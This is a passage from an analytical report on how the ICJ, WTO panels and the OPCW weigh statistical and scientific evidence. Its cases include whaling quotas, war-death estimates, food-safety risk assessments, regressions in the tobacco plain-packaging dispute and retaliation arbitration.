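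Japan's conduct weakened its case further. It killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in the first seven seasons, and in 2012–13 it took 103 minke whales against a target of 850. Japan blamed the shortfall partly on protest ships. But because it kept the targets and maintained that the research was still useful, the Court inferred that the research had never needed so many whales. UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) lists other grounds for doubt, including the programme's open-ended time frame and limited scientific output.

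By twelve votes to four, the Court held that the permits fell outside the research exception and ordered Japan to revoke them. Judge Hisashi Owada argued in dissent that Australia had to prove the programme unreasonable. His objection has force because a state that must explain its own figures loses if the explanation is poor, even if the figures are sound. The majority could answer that Japan was relying on an exception to a general ban and that only Japan knew how it had chosen the numbers. In 2015 Japan began a new Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and told the Court that it no longer accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about the sea's living resources. It left the whaling convention in 2019.

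### Pricing a damaged wetland

After finding a breach, the Court often has to put a figure on the harm, and it has been willing to use much rougher numbers for this. Nicaragua had dug channels through a Costa Rican wetland, felling nearly 300 trees. The Court held Nicaragua responsible in 2015 and addressed compensation in Costa Rica v. Nicaragua (2018), the first time it had valued environmental damage.

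Costa Rica's experts priced each benefit the wetland provided, such as timber, clean air, flood protection and wildlife habitat, and added up fifty years of losses to reach about $2.9 million. Nicaragua's experts estimated the cost of conserving a similar area until the damaged one recovered at no more than about $35,000. The estimates differed by a factor of about eighty because the methods differed, so better measurements would not have closed the gap.

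The Court adopted neither method, but assessed the loss as a whole and awarded $120,000. In paragraph 35 it explained that a lack of adequate evidence about the extent of the damage does not always rule out compensation. It followed the Trail Smelter arbitration of 1941, which concerned damage to farmland in the United States from a Canadian smelter's fumes. Under that decision, it is enough to show the extent of the damage "as a matter of just and reasonable inference", even if the result is only approximate. This rule applies only to the extent of the damage, so Costa Rica still had to prove that Nicaragua's digging had caused it.

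Nicaragua paid about $379,000 in all, more than half of it to reimburse costs that Costa Rica could document, such as monitoring the site. The reasoning behind the $120,000 is harder to follow. The Court named the factors it weighed, but another court with the same evidence could have awarded half or twice as much.

### Counting the dead in the Congo

The Court faced the same difficulty on a far larger scale in the case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. Ugandan forces fought in the DRC between 1998 and 2003, and in 2005 the Court held Uganda responsible for the unlawful use of force, widespread human rights violations and the plunder of natural resources. The two states could not agree on compensation, so the case returned to the Court. The DRC claimed more than $11 billion, partly for 180,000 civilian deaths.

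The best-known figures for the war came from surveys by the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation. Interviewers asked a sample of households who had died since a fixed date, which gave a death rate. To estimate excess deaths, the researchers subtracted the rate they would expect without a war, then multiplied the difference by the population and the length of the period. The 2004 survey found 2.1 deaths per 1,000 people a month, against an assumed normal rate of 1.5, the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Together with earlier surveys, this led to an estimate of 3.9 million excess deaths since 1998.

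The estimate depends heavily on the assumed normal death rate. If the Congolese rate in peacetime was really 2.0, the excess found in 2004 shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1, a sixth of the published figure. The sampling error was also large, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.6 for the measured rate. Most of the dead died of disease and hunger, in a war that involved several foreign armies and many militias. A survey of this kind may describe the war's toll fairly well without giving a court any way to work out Uganda's share.

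In 2020 the Court appointed four experts on three kinds of damage, according to Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million*. Uganda had objected that this would relieve the DRC of proving its own claim. Two of the experts dealt with loss of life. Debarati Guha-Sapir, an epidemiologist, used mortality surveys to estimate excess deaths, a method that produces totals in the millions. Henrik Urdal, a conflict researcher, drew on the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records deaths event by event from news and other reports. The program's totals are much smaller because they exclude deaths from disease and hunger, as well as unreported killings.

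In Armed Activities (2022), paragraph 162, the Court held that neither the DRC's material nor the reports of the experts and UN bodies were enough to determine "a precise or even an approximate number" of deaths for which Uganda owed reparation. It then said that the evidence suggested a range of 10,000 to 15,000, but did not show how it derived this range. The range is closer to event-by-event counts than to the survey estimates, which fits the Court's insistence on a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between Uganda's breaches and the harm.

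Because Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri, it had a duty to protect people there from other armed groups as well as from its own troops. The Court therefore required Uganda to prove that a particular injury in Ituri did not result from its failure to meet that duty (para. 78). Elsewhere the burden of proof stayed with the DRC.

The Court awarded a global sum, a single amount for a whole category of harm, rather than multiplying deaths by an amount per death. Paragraph 106 allows such a sum exceptionally, where the evidence leaves no doubt that a wrongful act caused a substantiated injury but does not permit a precise evaluation of its scale. The sum must lie within the range that the evidence indicates, and the Court may take fairness into account. The table compares the DRC's rounded claims with the awards listed in Panafrican News Agency's *ICC orders Uganda to pay $325 million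 reparation to DR Congo*.

| Kind of damage | DRC's claim | Award |
|---|---|---|
| To persons | $4.35 billion | $225 million |
| To property | $240 million | $40 million |
| To natural resources | $1.04 billion | $60 million |
| To the economy as a whole | $5.7 billion | nothing |

The DRC's largest claim also relied most heavily on statistics. It was based on a University of Kinshasa study that estimated how much the economy would have grown without the war. The Court rejected the claim because the DRC had not shown a sufficiently direct causal link to Uganda's conduct. In the other categories, the harm was certain and only its extent was in doubt.

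The $225 million award covered deaths, injuries, rape, the recruitment of child soldiers and the displacement of between 100,000 and 500,000 people, and the Court did not give an amount for each death. If the whole sum had been for the 10,000 to 15,000 people killed, it would have come to between $15,000 and $22,500 each, so the actual amount must have been lower. *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v. Uganda*, a case note, points to the difficulty of quantifying harm and ensuring fair reparations, and Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* finds that the judgment opened new questions about evidence. One of these is whether a state that pays for a careful survey will receive more than a state that offers a rough guess. The judgment does not make this clear, so states have little reason to pay for such surveys.

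### Ten thousand deaths in Rakhine

Nobody had counted the dead in The Gambia v. Myanmar. The Court accepted an estimate from the UN Fact-Finding Mission, according to Hindustan Times' *From a word coined in 1944 to ICJ's Rohingya ruling*, and called it "supported by the record". The mission had described the figure as conservative in 2018. According to Aceris Law, the Court did not conclusively determine the total.

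These accounts attribute the figure to the mission, not to any one survey. The best-known survey, by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, produced an estimate of similar scale. In November 2017 its teams interviewed refugee households in Bangladesh with 11,426 members in total and found that about 2.3% had died in the month after 25 August, with a margin of error from 1.9% to 2.7%. The charity applied these rates to the roughly 504,000 people who had recently reached the camps it covered, which gave between 9,400 and 13,800 deaths. Families attributed 71.7% of the deaths to violence, so the lower estimate implies that at least 6,700 people were killed, including 730 children under five, according to a 2026 statement by the charity.

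At the upper end, the same calculation gives about 9,900 violent deaths. If "at least 10,000" means people killed by violence, the survey alone therefore supports it less well than the similar totals suggest. The survey probably missed some deaths, since nobody could report on a family with no survivors and it covered a single month. It may also have overcounted, for instance if two households reported the same dead cousin. The mission had other evidence too, including testimony about particular massacres.

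The Court could leave the total open because its finding did not depend on it. As Aceris Law explains, the killings did not have to reach a minimum number to count as an act of genocide, and their scale mattered only as evidence of intent. Ten thousand deaths would be about 1.2% of the 815,000 Rohingya who lived in northern Rakhine. The majority would have relied on the same features of the attacks whether the true number was 8,000 or 14,000. Ten thousand was a low estimate, but for children under five the Court cited a high one, "up to" 2,109 deaths, as reported in WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026). Neither figure will be enough to set compensation, which the Court has left to a later phase. The parties will then have to argue about the methods behind the estimates, and Myanmar will have a reason to attack each assumption.

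### Scientific reports that governments have approved

The judges had less difficulty with the science in their July 2025 advisory opinion on states' obligations over climate change. They relied mainly on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments, and called them the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change. The Court also met a group of IPCC authors before the hearings and announced the meeting publicly. This partly answers the complaint about phantom experts, although the states could not cross-examine the group.

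IPCC reports are unusually easy for a court to accept because they define their terms numerically ("very likely" means a probability of at least 90%) and governments approve the summaries line by line. A state that has approved a summary would find it hard to dispute its contents before the Court. The reports established that emissions cause harm, but not how much of that harm any one state is responsible for. The Court did not have to decide whether a particular state had caused a particular flood, because its climate opinion was advisory and had no defendant. It held that a claimant can in principle establish such a link, but must do so case by case.

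### Estimating harm and proving a breach

In Armed Activities the Court said that the standard of proof is higher for establishing responsibility than for reparation, which "calls for some flexibility" (para. 124). One reason is that a state which has already broken the law should not escape payment because the war it fought destroyed the records. Another is that a court with weak figures can award less compensation, as this one did, whereas it must find either that a state breached its obligations or that it did not.

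Estimates do enter disputes about breach, but the Court often avoids choosing between them. In a 2015 case, Nicaragua complained that a road built by Costa Rica was filling the San Juan river with sediment. The two sides' experts disagreed about the quantity, but the Court concluded from their estimates that the road added at most 2% to the river's load, which did not amount to significant harm. Judges need not decide whose estimate is right when even the accuser's is too small. The Myanmar estimate presented the opposite situation, since any plausible total was large enough. The decision is harder when the accuser would win on its own estimate but lose on the defendant's, and Pulp Mills is a discouraging precedent for an accuser in that position.

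Whaling is only an apparent exception. The Court relied on statistics to decide whether Japan had broken the treaty, but it did not accept anyone's estimate as proof. It never calculated how many whales a sound study would need, and Australia did not have to supply the number. Japan lost because it could not explain its own figures. A state that accuses another using its own statistics cannot count on the same treatment, unless the treaty, like the whaling convention, forbids the conduct in general and leaves the accused state to justify an exception.

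## How World Trade Organization panels weigh risk assessments and econometrics

The dissenters in Pulp Mills wanted the ICJ to handle scientific evidence as World Trade Organization panels do, by appointing scientists and letting both sides question them. WTO panels have had far more practice, because a government that bans a food or regulates the look of cigarette packets often has to defend its evidence when the measure costs foreign sellers money and their governments complain. The complaining state makes a prima facie case and the defending state answers it. The panel may consult experts before making its findings.

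### From complaint to finding

The WTO's rule on the burden of proof comes from US – Wool Shirts (1997). In 1995 the United States limited imports of woven wool shirts and blouses from India, which it said were damaging its own industry. India complained, and the two governments disagreed about whether India had to show that the limit was unlawful or the United States had to show that it was justified. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, placed the burden on whichever side asserts a claim or a defence (p. 14). India therefore first had to produce enough evidence to raise a presumption that the limit was unlawful. Once a side has raised such a presumption, the burden shifts, and the other side "will fail unless it adduces sufficient evidence to rebut the presumption".

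When the burden "shifts" to a defending state, mainly the evidential burden moves, as in the cod dispute, so the state does not necessarily lose just because the panel is unsure. Kim explains in *Burden of Proof and the Prima Facie Case* that if the evidence is evenly balanced, the panel has to give one side the benefit of the doubt. A 1999 panel on American trade legislation gave the benefit of the doubt to the defending state because the complainant had borne the original burden.

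Suresh (2023) notes in *Re-Calibrating the Standard of Review of Scientific Evidence in WTO Dispute Settlement* that in disputes over food safety and animal and plant disease, panels must seek advice from experts they choose in consultation with the parties. The experts usually answer written questions and then meet the panel and both governments, so both sides know who is advising the panel. The ICJ, by contrast, has consulted "phantom experts" without disclosing them to the parties.

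A panel may not use its experts to build a case the complainant never made. In Japan – Agricultural Products II (1999), the United States challenged Japan's rule that exporters test a pest treatment separately on each variety of fruit. The panel's experts suggested a less burdensome alternative, measuring how much fumigant each variety absorbs, and the panel relied on it. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because the United States had not argued for this alternative.

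When the United States challenged Turkey's restrictions on rice imports, Turkey declined to hand over documents that the WTO panel had requested. *Rice Age*, a commentary on the 2007 panel report, concludes that such a refusal may greatly reduce what the complainant has to show, because the panel may be prepared to infer the missing facts. This resembles the ICJ's rule from Corfu Channel, but a WTO panel has usually asked for specific documents, so it knows what the state refused to produce.

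No WTO agreement sets a standard of proof, and panels do not express their confidence as a percentage. In disputes about science, the standard of review has mattered more than the standard of proof.

### The cancer estimate in EC – Hormones

The European Communities (now the EU) banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a state may choose how much risk it will accept, even none, but it must base its measure on a risk assessment.

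In EC – Hormones (1998), the Appellate Body rejected the panel's view that the Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement requires an evaluation of the probability of harm. For risks in food, the text refers to the "potential" for adverse effects, which is a lower threshold. A government therefore does not have to show a risk of any minimum size (para. 186), and it may rely on a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected (para. 194). But a purely theoretical risk is not enough, since no scientist can prove that a substance will never harm anyone.

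One of the panel's experts, George Lucier, estimated that of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. Several thousand of those cases might come from oestrogens taken in from outside the body, and one would come from eating meat from treated cattle, even if farmers used the hormones as prescribed. One case in a million women is a tiny risk for an individual but would mean well over a hundred cases across the European Communities of the time.

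The Appellate Body found Lucier's estimate insufficient because he had not carried out or supervised studies of hormone residues in meat, while studies of those residues had found them safe when farmers followed good practice (para. 198). The European Communities lost, though the Appellate Body did not object to the size of the risk Lucier estimated.

Lucier's estimate addressed the specific question, but the Appellate Body had no way to check how he had reached it. A government could have won with a qualitative risk assessment based on research into treated meat. The ICJ similarly gave more weight to Japan's failure to explain its whaling quotas than to the quotas themselves.

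### Reviewing a risk assessment and deciding the science

The European Communities kept their ban, and in 1999 the United States and Canada began authorised retaliation. After commissioning new studies, the Europeans banned one hormone permanently and the other five provisionally in 2003, said they now complied, and complained that the retaliation continued.

The new panel consulted scientists and compared their views with the European risk assessment. In US – Continued Suspension (2008), the Appellate Body held that it had gone too far. The panel had in effect surveyed its experts and asked whether most of them, or the one who argued most thoroughly, agreed with the Europeans. That amounts to making a new risk assessment, which is a job for governments. As Suresh sets out the ruling, a panel should instead ask four questions:

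- whether the scientific views behind the measure come from qualified and respected sources;
- whether the reasoning from the evidence is objective and coherent;
- whether the evidence sufficiently supports the government's conclusions;
- whether the results of the assessment sufficiently warrant the measure.

Suppose a government bans a hormone because a scientist at a respected laboratory has published careful evidence that its residues may cause tumours, though four other experts think the residues harmless. A panel deciding the science itself would probably side with the four. But a panel reviewing the government's risk assessment asks whether the one scientist's work is respectable and whether the government reasoned coherently from it, so the ban may well survive.

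The Appellate Body also objected to two of the panel's experts because they had helped to prepare the international assessments that the Europeans were disputing. Choosing experts is a weak point of the procedure, since the people who know most about a substance have often already judged it. The Appellate Body could not complete the analysis, so it never decided whether the new ban was lawful. In 2009 the two sides settled the American dispute, mainly by giving American producers a larger quota for untreated beef.

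### A negligible chance, multiplied by 150 million apples

Australia kept out New Zealand apples for most of a century because it feared fire blight, a bacterial disease that kills apple and pear trees. In 2006 its quarantine officials published a risk assessment that allowed imports only under strict conditions, which New Zealand complained amounted to a ban. Under WTO rules, a government must evaluate how likely a plant pest is to enter and spread, but it may express that likelihood in words rather than numbers.

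Australia's analysts estimated the risk numerically by dividing the route from a New Zealand orchard to an Australian tree into steps, such as a picked apple carrying the bacteria, the bacteria surviving cold storage, and the bacteria reaching a tree that can catch the disease. The analysts had little data for many steps, so they chose a verbal category for each of these and used the range of probabilities attached to it.

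| Category | Range of probabilities |
|---|---|
| High | 0.7 to 1 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Low | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Very low | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| Extremely low | one in a million to 0.001 |
| Negligible | 0 to one in a million |

A computer then repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them along the route, for an expected trade of about 150 million apples a year. For a negligible event, the officials weighted every value between zero and one in a million equally, so the average was one in two million.

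That average matters because the volume of trade is large. Suppose one apple in 25, or 6 million a year, arrives carrying the bacteria. If each has a one-in-two-million chance of passing them to a tree, the model predicts three infections a year. But the officials had defined a negligible event as one that would almost certainly not occur. If the true chance is one in a billion, the expected number is 0.006 a year, or one infection in roughly 170 years. Both probabilities fall in the same category, although they lead to opposite decisions about imports.

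In Australia – Apples (2010), the panel concluded, after hearing its experts, that the range for negligible events would overstate the risk. It also criticised the equal weighting of values within that range, since values near zero are more plausible for such events. The range was the more serious fault, because even a distribution that peaks at zero and slopes down to one in a million has an average of one in three million, which would still mean two infections a year in the example.

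The panel examined whether Australia's reasoning was coherent and did not offer a better probability of its own. The reasoning was incoherent because Australia called an event almost impossible and then predicted that it would happen every year. On appeal, Australia argued that scientists must use judgement where data are missing and that its judgements fell within the range the scientific community would accept. As Suresh explains, the Appellate Body answered that a panel should check whether the scientific basis is legitimate and whether the assessor reasoned from it objectively and coherently. Expert judgement is allowed, but the assessor has to show how the experts reached it. The Appellate Body upheld the finding against the assessment, and Australia began to admit New Zealand apples in 2011.

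The Appellate Body also reversed a finding in New Zealand's favour that milder conditions would protect Australian orchards well enough. The panel had inferred this from the faults in Australia's assessment. A flawed estimate of a risk does not show that the risk is small, so New Zealand needed its own evidence on that point.

### Did plain packaging reduce smoking?

The dispute over tobacco packets is the richest example of regression evidence. Since December 2012 Australia has required all tobacco products to come in drab brown packs without logos, with the brand name in a standard typeface. According to the McCabe Centre for Law and Cancer's *The Australia – Plain Packaging disputes at the WTO* (2021), five states challenged the law, though Ukraine later dropped out, and 41 states took part in the proceedings in some form. The panel found for Australia in June 2018. Honduras and the Dominican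 Republic appealed, and the Appellate Body ruled against them in June 2020.

One of the main claims was that the plain packaging law restricted trade more than was necessary to protect health. As Buzard and Voon (2019) describe in *How Trade-Restrictive is Standardised Packaging?*, the panel reasoned that the law applied equally to all brands, so it restricted trade only by reducing smoking and therefore imports. Any alternative that reduced smoking as much would restrict trade as much. The dispute therefore centred on whether plain packaging worked, and the complainants had to show that it did not.

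*Evidentiary Challenges for Public Health Regulation in International Trade and Investment Law* (Voon, 2015) points out that a country that acts first has little direct evidence and must rely on substitutes such as surveys of consumers' intentions. Australia had studies of how plain packs affected the appeal of cigarettes and attention to health warnings. The complainants called this research biased and careless, but the panel found it reputable. By the time the evidence closed in March 2016, about three years of data on actual smoking were also available.

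Smoking had been falling in Australia for years, so a further fall proved nothing. Each side's economists had to estimate what would have happened without the new packs, with models of roughly this form:

smoking rate in month *t* = starting level + *b* × *t* + *c* × tax + *d* × packaging + chance variation

The packaging variable is 0 before the law took effect and 1 afterwards. The parties disputed *d*, the change in smoking associated with the new packs after accounting for the trend and tobacco taxes. Australia's expert, the economist Tasneem Chipty, estimated that *d* was negative and statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so large an estimate. The experts for Honduras, the Dominican Republic and Indonesia mostly found no such effect.

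They had used much the same data. As the WTO Appellate Body's *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging* (2020) recounts, the results depended heavily on how each expert dealt with the trend and with taxes. The complainants' economists used three different tax variables at various times, and the panel tested each choice:

- **Price.** The price of a packet reflects taxes, but also everything else that influences it, possibly including plain packaging. A model that holds price constant may then hide part of the effect of the packs. Economists call this endogeneity.
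- **Tax level.** This avoids the problem with prices, but assumes that a tax rise twice as large has twice the effect. For cigarette consumption, Chipty's tests rejected that assumption.
- **A separate marker for each tax rise.** Chipty used this method, which lets each rise have its own effect. When the panel replaced her markers with the tax level in her consumption model, the effect of plain packaging was no longer statistically significant.

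Honduras' expert, Jonathan Klick, modelled the trend in smoking as a curve and showed that this fitted the data better than a straight line. The panel suspected overfitting, because a curve that can bend downwards may follow the fall in smoking so closely that it leaves nothing for taxes or packaging to explain. One sign of this was that the price variable in Klick's model was not significant either.

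The panel used tobacco taxes to check the models. All the parties agreed that these taxes are one of the most effective ways to reduce smoking, so if a model shows no effect of tax, there is reason to doubt its results on packaging. This is a sensible test, but a model can pass it for the wrong reasons, and judges have to apply it to both sides.

In the dispute over Australia's plain packaging of tobacco, the Dominican Republic argued that Chipty's model of cigarette consumption showed the tax rise of September 2013 increasing consumption, a kind of result she had earlier called "nonsensical". It added that the stronger this tax effect became, the larger the apparent effect of plain packaging. Australia replied that Chipty had only five months of data after the tax rise, too few to estimate its effect precisely, and that this did not affect her estimate for packaging. The panel accepted the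 Dominican Republic's argument onto the record but did not address it in its report. The Appellate Body held that this was an error, but that it did not affect the separate findings on smoking rates.

The panel considered Australia's models more credible than the complainants', though not free of faults. It found "some econometric evidence" that the packs, together with Australia's larger health warnings, had helped to reduce smoking. No model could separate the effects of the two measures, because they began at the same time. The panel then weighed this evidence alongside the earlier research and the surveys, and found that the packaging laws were apt to reduce smoking and did contribute to reducing it.

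### Problems that the panel raised itself

The panel made two criticisms that neither side had raised. One was multicollinearity, where two explanatory variables move together so closely that a regression cannot separate their effects. Cigarette prices rose steadily over time, so the price variable and the trend carried much the same information.

Statisticians measure overlap among explanatory variables with the variance inflation factor, 1 ÷ (1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of one variable's variation that the others predict. The Dominican Republic said the panel had used a threshold of 14. At that value, the other variables predict about 93% of the variation, and the margin of error for that variable's estimated effect is almost four times as wide as it would be without the overlap.

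The other criticism concerned non-stationarity, which means that a series drifts over time without returning to a stable average. An ordinary regression can show a close relationship between two drifting series, such as the price of bread and the number of satellites in orbit, even when neither affects the other.

Both are textbook problems, and the Appellate Body accepted that a panel may apply well-known statistical tests to statistical evidence, provided it respects the parties' right to be heard. It treated points raised late by a party's expert differently. Chipty had questioned the complainants' tax variable only in her last report, but the panel could still rely on her criticism, because experts are responsible for checking their own assumptions and one side's evidence has to come last.

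The panel did not give the complainants a proper chance to answer points it had raised itself, and the majority of the Appellate Body members on the case held that this denied them due process. The ruling did not change the outcome, because the panel's overall conclusion rested on much more than the regressions. In a separate opinion, one member wrote that the Appellate Body had not needed to decide the appellants' claims about the law's contribution to public health, and also addressed due process.

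The majority was right about the procedure, as later events showed. The Dominican Republic argued on appeal that many of Australia's own models reached the panel's threshold of 14. If so, the panel had faulted one side for a weakness that both shared. The Appellate Body declined to consider the calculation because it reviews law and does not reopen the facts. The complainants had therefore learned which test the panel was using too late to respond to it before the panel, and could not have their response considered on appeal. A panel can avoid this by sending the parties written questions about its statistical doubts, as it does with its scientific experts.

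### Would a fixed significance level help?

Panels often prefer to avoid quantitative evidence altogether. *Communication and Interpretation Challenges Related to Economic Evidence in Trade Disputes* (Iacovides and Jansen, 2015) attributes this partly to a difference in how economists and lawyers argue. An economist's formula shows every unknown quantity, whereas a legal argument can hide its unknowns, so lawyers come to see the formula as less reliable. A formula also leaves less room for the deliberate vagueness adjudicators sometimes use to leave a question for a later case. The paper recommends guidelines and benchmarks for judging such evidence.

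An article published in 2016 proposed a benchmark for deciding when a statistical test amounts to prima facie evidence. The test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Analysts reject the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below a chosen significance level, which is the false-positive rate they are willing to accept.

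The proposal sets the significance level according to the kind of claim. A state that claims an effect exists, for example that a subsidy lowered prices, makes a positive claim and has to reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level. A state that claims there is no effect, as the tobacco complainants did, makes a negative claim and succeeds if the test fails to reject the null hypothesis at the 10% level.

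The levels differ because the two outcomes of a test are not equally informative. Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence of an effect, but failing to reject it may only mean that the data were poor. A test detects effects more easily at the 10% level than at 5%, so 10% is a stricter standard for a state that wants to show there is no effect. If the p-value is 0.07, neither side has a prima facie case on that evidence. The article allows panels to adjust the levels from case to case.

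The main objection concerns negative claims, such as the claim that a measure has no effect, because a complainant could meet the 10% test simply by bringing weak data. Suppose that plain packaging really cut the smoking rate by half a percentage point, and that the estimate has a standard error (its typical chance deviation) of the same size. A test at 10% would miss the effect about 74% of the time, and each miss would give the complainants a prima facie case for a false claim. A test at 5% would miss it 83% of the time, so moving from 5% to 10% helps only slightly. If better data reduced the standard error to 0.2 points, the 10% test would miss the effect only about 20% of the time.

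A panel can ask for the range of effects that the data allow. If a measure's estimated effect on the smoking rate is zero, with a standard error of half a percentage point, the 90% confidence interval runs from a cut of about 0.8 points to a rise of the same size. In a country with about 18 million adults, the measure could therefore have led nearly 150,000 people to stop smoking or never start. A state that claims there was no effect should have to say how small an effect would be too small to matter, and then show that the interval excludes anything larger.

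For American trade cases, *Inference for Econometric Modeling in Antidumping, Countervailing Duty, and Safeguard Investigations* similarly suggests reporting p-values, with confidence intervals at several levels, instead of treating statistical significance as a verdict on whether imports injured an industry. *Towards the dismissal of null hypothesis/statistical significance testing in public health* (Vinceti and Filippini, 2021) proposes abandoning significance tests in public health and public law. *How severity analysis can help courts better assess econometric evidence* (Padilla, Klein and colleagues, 2026) recommends that courts in cartel cases consider how much confidence an estimate deserves, so that they can weigh it against other evidence. None of these works replies to the WTO proposal, but all of them give reasons against using a single cut-off.

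Lawyers may also misread the significance level. According to Oxera's *Unreliable evidence?* (2018), people often mistake this false-positive rate for the overall chance that a finding is false.

The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* observes that a significance level should in principle reflect how serious each kind of mistake would be, but that practitioners usually pick a customary figure. It adds that fixing the level beforehand prevents anyone from choosing it to produce the result they want. This is the best argument for having panels set their thresholds in advance, because a panel that names its threshold only after seeing the p-values invites the suspicion that it chose the winner first.

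The plain packaging dispute suggests, however, that a fixed significance level would decide few hard cases. Both sides used customary significance levels but still disagreed because they chose different trends, tax variables and starting dates. An expert who tries twenty versions of a model and reports the most favourable one can meet almost any threshold. Panels would gain more from requiring both sides to disclose every version they ran, and to agree on the data and the main checks before anyone estimates the disputed effect.

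### From a finding to retaliation

A state that wins before a panel cannot retaliate at once. The panel recommends that the loser bring its measure into line with the rules, and the loser normally has a reasonable period to do so, for which the guideline is 15 months. If the two sides then disagree about whether it has complied, a further panel can decide. The winner may ask the WTO's members for permission to suspend trade concessions only after this, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The members grant the request unless all of them, including the winner, agree to refuse it.

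The amount of retaliation must match the trade the winning state is losing because of the unlawful measure, with nothing added as punishment. If the losing state disputes the proposed figure, the matter goes to arbitrators, usually the original panel. The burden of proof also shifts to the losing state, which must show that the figure is too high.

Iacovides and Jansen point out that arbitrators cannot avoid economics, because they must estimate how much trade there would have been if the losing government had complied. In the dispute over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, the United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year and Canada against C$75 million. The arbitrators estimated how much more beef each country could have sold to Europe without the ban, taking into account Europe's import quotas. In 1999 they allowed the United States $116.8 million a year and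 Canada C$11.3 million.

More recent arbitrators have used formal models, whose results can depend heavily on a single assumption. In 2022, arbitrators allowed China to retaliate against the United States over unlawful anti-subsidy duties by up to $645 million a year. China had asked for $2.4 billion. The arbitrators used a standard model in which buyers treat the same product from different countries as similar but not identical. The model requires a value for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers.

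Suppose an unlawful duty adds 20% to the price of a product, and exporters still sell $100 million of it. Ignoring any effect on rivals' prices, an elasticity of 3 implies that exporters would sell about $173 million without the duty, a loss of $73 million. An elasticity of 6 implies sales of about $299 million and a loss of $199 million. Economists' estimates often differ by that much, so the arbitrators' choice of elasticity can matter more than the trade records.

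Arbitrators accept such uncertainty because the breach is no longer in dispute, only the size of the loss. The ICJ accepted rough figures in Armed Activities for the same reason.

### Panels without an appeals body

A panel's findings take effect only if WTO members adopt its report. A losing state can now prevent this by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case, and the winner then can't obtain authorisation to retaliate. Losing states have blocked more than two dozen reports this way since December 2019. In response, the EU passed a law in 2021 that lets it retaliate on the basis of a panel's findings, without the WTO's permission, when another state blocks a dispute in this way.

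As a substitute for the Appellate Body, some WTO members have agreed to send appeals in disputes with each other to arbitrators, under an interim arrangement that began in 2020. The participants include the EU, China, Japan, Brazil, Canada, Australia and, since 2025, the United Kingdom, but not the United States or India. In other disputes, nobody can correct a panel that overlooks an argument about a regression or uses a statistical test without giving the parties a chance to comment on it. The losing state can only block the whole report, including the parts that the panel got right.

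Panels have continued to review statistics. In January 2025 one ruled on Indonesia's complaint against EU limits on biofuel made from palm oil, nine months after the members adopted a similar report on a complaint by Malaysia. The EU's concern is that when farmers sell a crop for fuel, others clear forest elsewhere to replace the lost food. It decided to stop counting biofuels with a high risk of this effect towards its renewable energy targets by 2030, and used a formula to identify them. A crop counts as high-risk if its planted area has grown fast enough and if the following share exceeds 10%:

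(share of expansion into forest + 2.6 × share into peatland) ÷ productivity factor

For palm oil, the EU's data put 45% of expansion on forest and 23% on peatland, with a productivity factor of 2.5 because oil palms yield so much per hectare. The result was about 42%, far above the threshold, while soya's was 8%, just below it. But soya was expanding by about 3.2 million hectares a year, against 0.7 million for oil palm, so the two crops were replacing similar areas of forest, roughly 255,000 hectares a year for soya and 316,000 for oil palm. A limit on total forest loss might have treated them alike.

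The panels accepted that the EU could pursue this aim and did not replace the formula with one of their own. But they found that the EU had applied its rules in a discriminatory way, partly because it had not reviewed the underlying data in time. As in the disputes over hormones and apples, a government may choose its own method of estimating a risk, but it must keep the estimate coherent and up to date.

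## How the OPCW gets from a sample to a finding of responsibility

Unlike a WTO panel, which weighs evidence that governments bring to it, the OPCW has to gather much of its own evidence, sometimes in a war zone and against the wishes of the suspected state. Its chemists can tell with great confidence whether a soil sample contains the nerve agent sarin, but the sample alone does not show who dropped the sarin. In Syria, the OPCW gave these two questions to separate teams, which described their certainty in different words.

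### Getting inspectors to the site

The International Peace Institute (2017) describes two routes to an investigation under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article X is for establishing whether anyone used chemical weapons. Article IX can, in certain cases, be used to establish whether a particular member state did.

Under Article IX, a state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. The other state has no right to refuse. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, and only if three-quarters of its 41 members (31 votes) decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote. If the treaty instead required a majority to approve each inspection, a state could block one by persuading enough members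 to abstain.

States have nevertheless avoided the procedure. According to an overview of OPCW sampling written in about 2014, no challenge inspection had taken place, and none is known to have followed. One reason may be that inspectors can be kept outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after arriving in the country, which gives a violator time to clean up. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser has also given its rival a kind of acquittal, and it may have to pay part of the cost if the Council decides that it abused its right to request an inspection.

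The OPCW's Director-General can also start an investigation. In April 2014, after reports of chlorine attacks in Syria's civil war, he set up a Fact-Finding Mission with the Syrian government's agreement. The mission had to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but not who had done so.

### The journey of a soil sample

The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis During Investigations of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* (1997) assumes that an inspection team will rarely arrive sooner than three to five days after an attack. By then, much of the agent in soil from a bomb crater, for example, may have evaporated or broken down, so the laboratories may have to look for traces of what it leaves behind.

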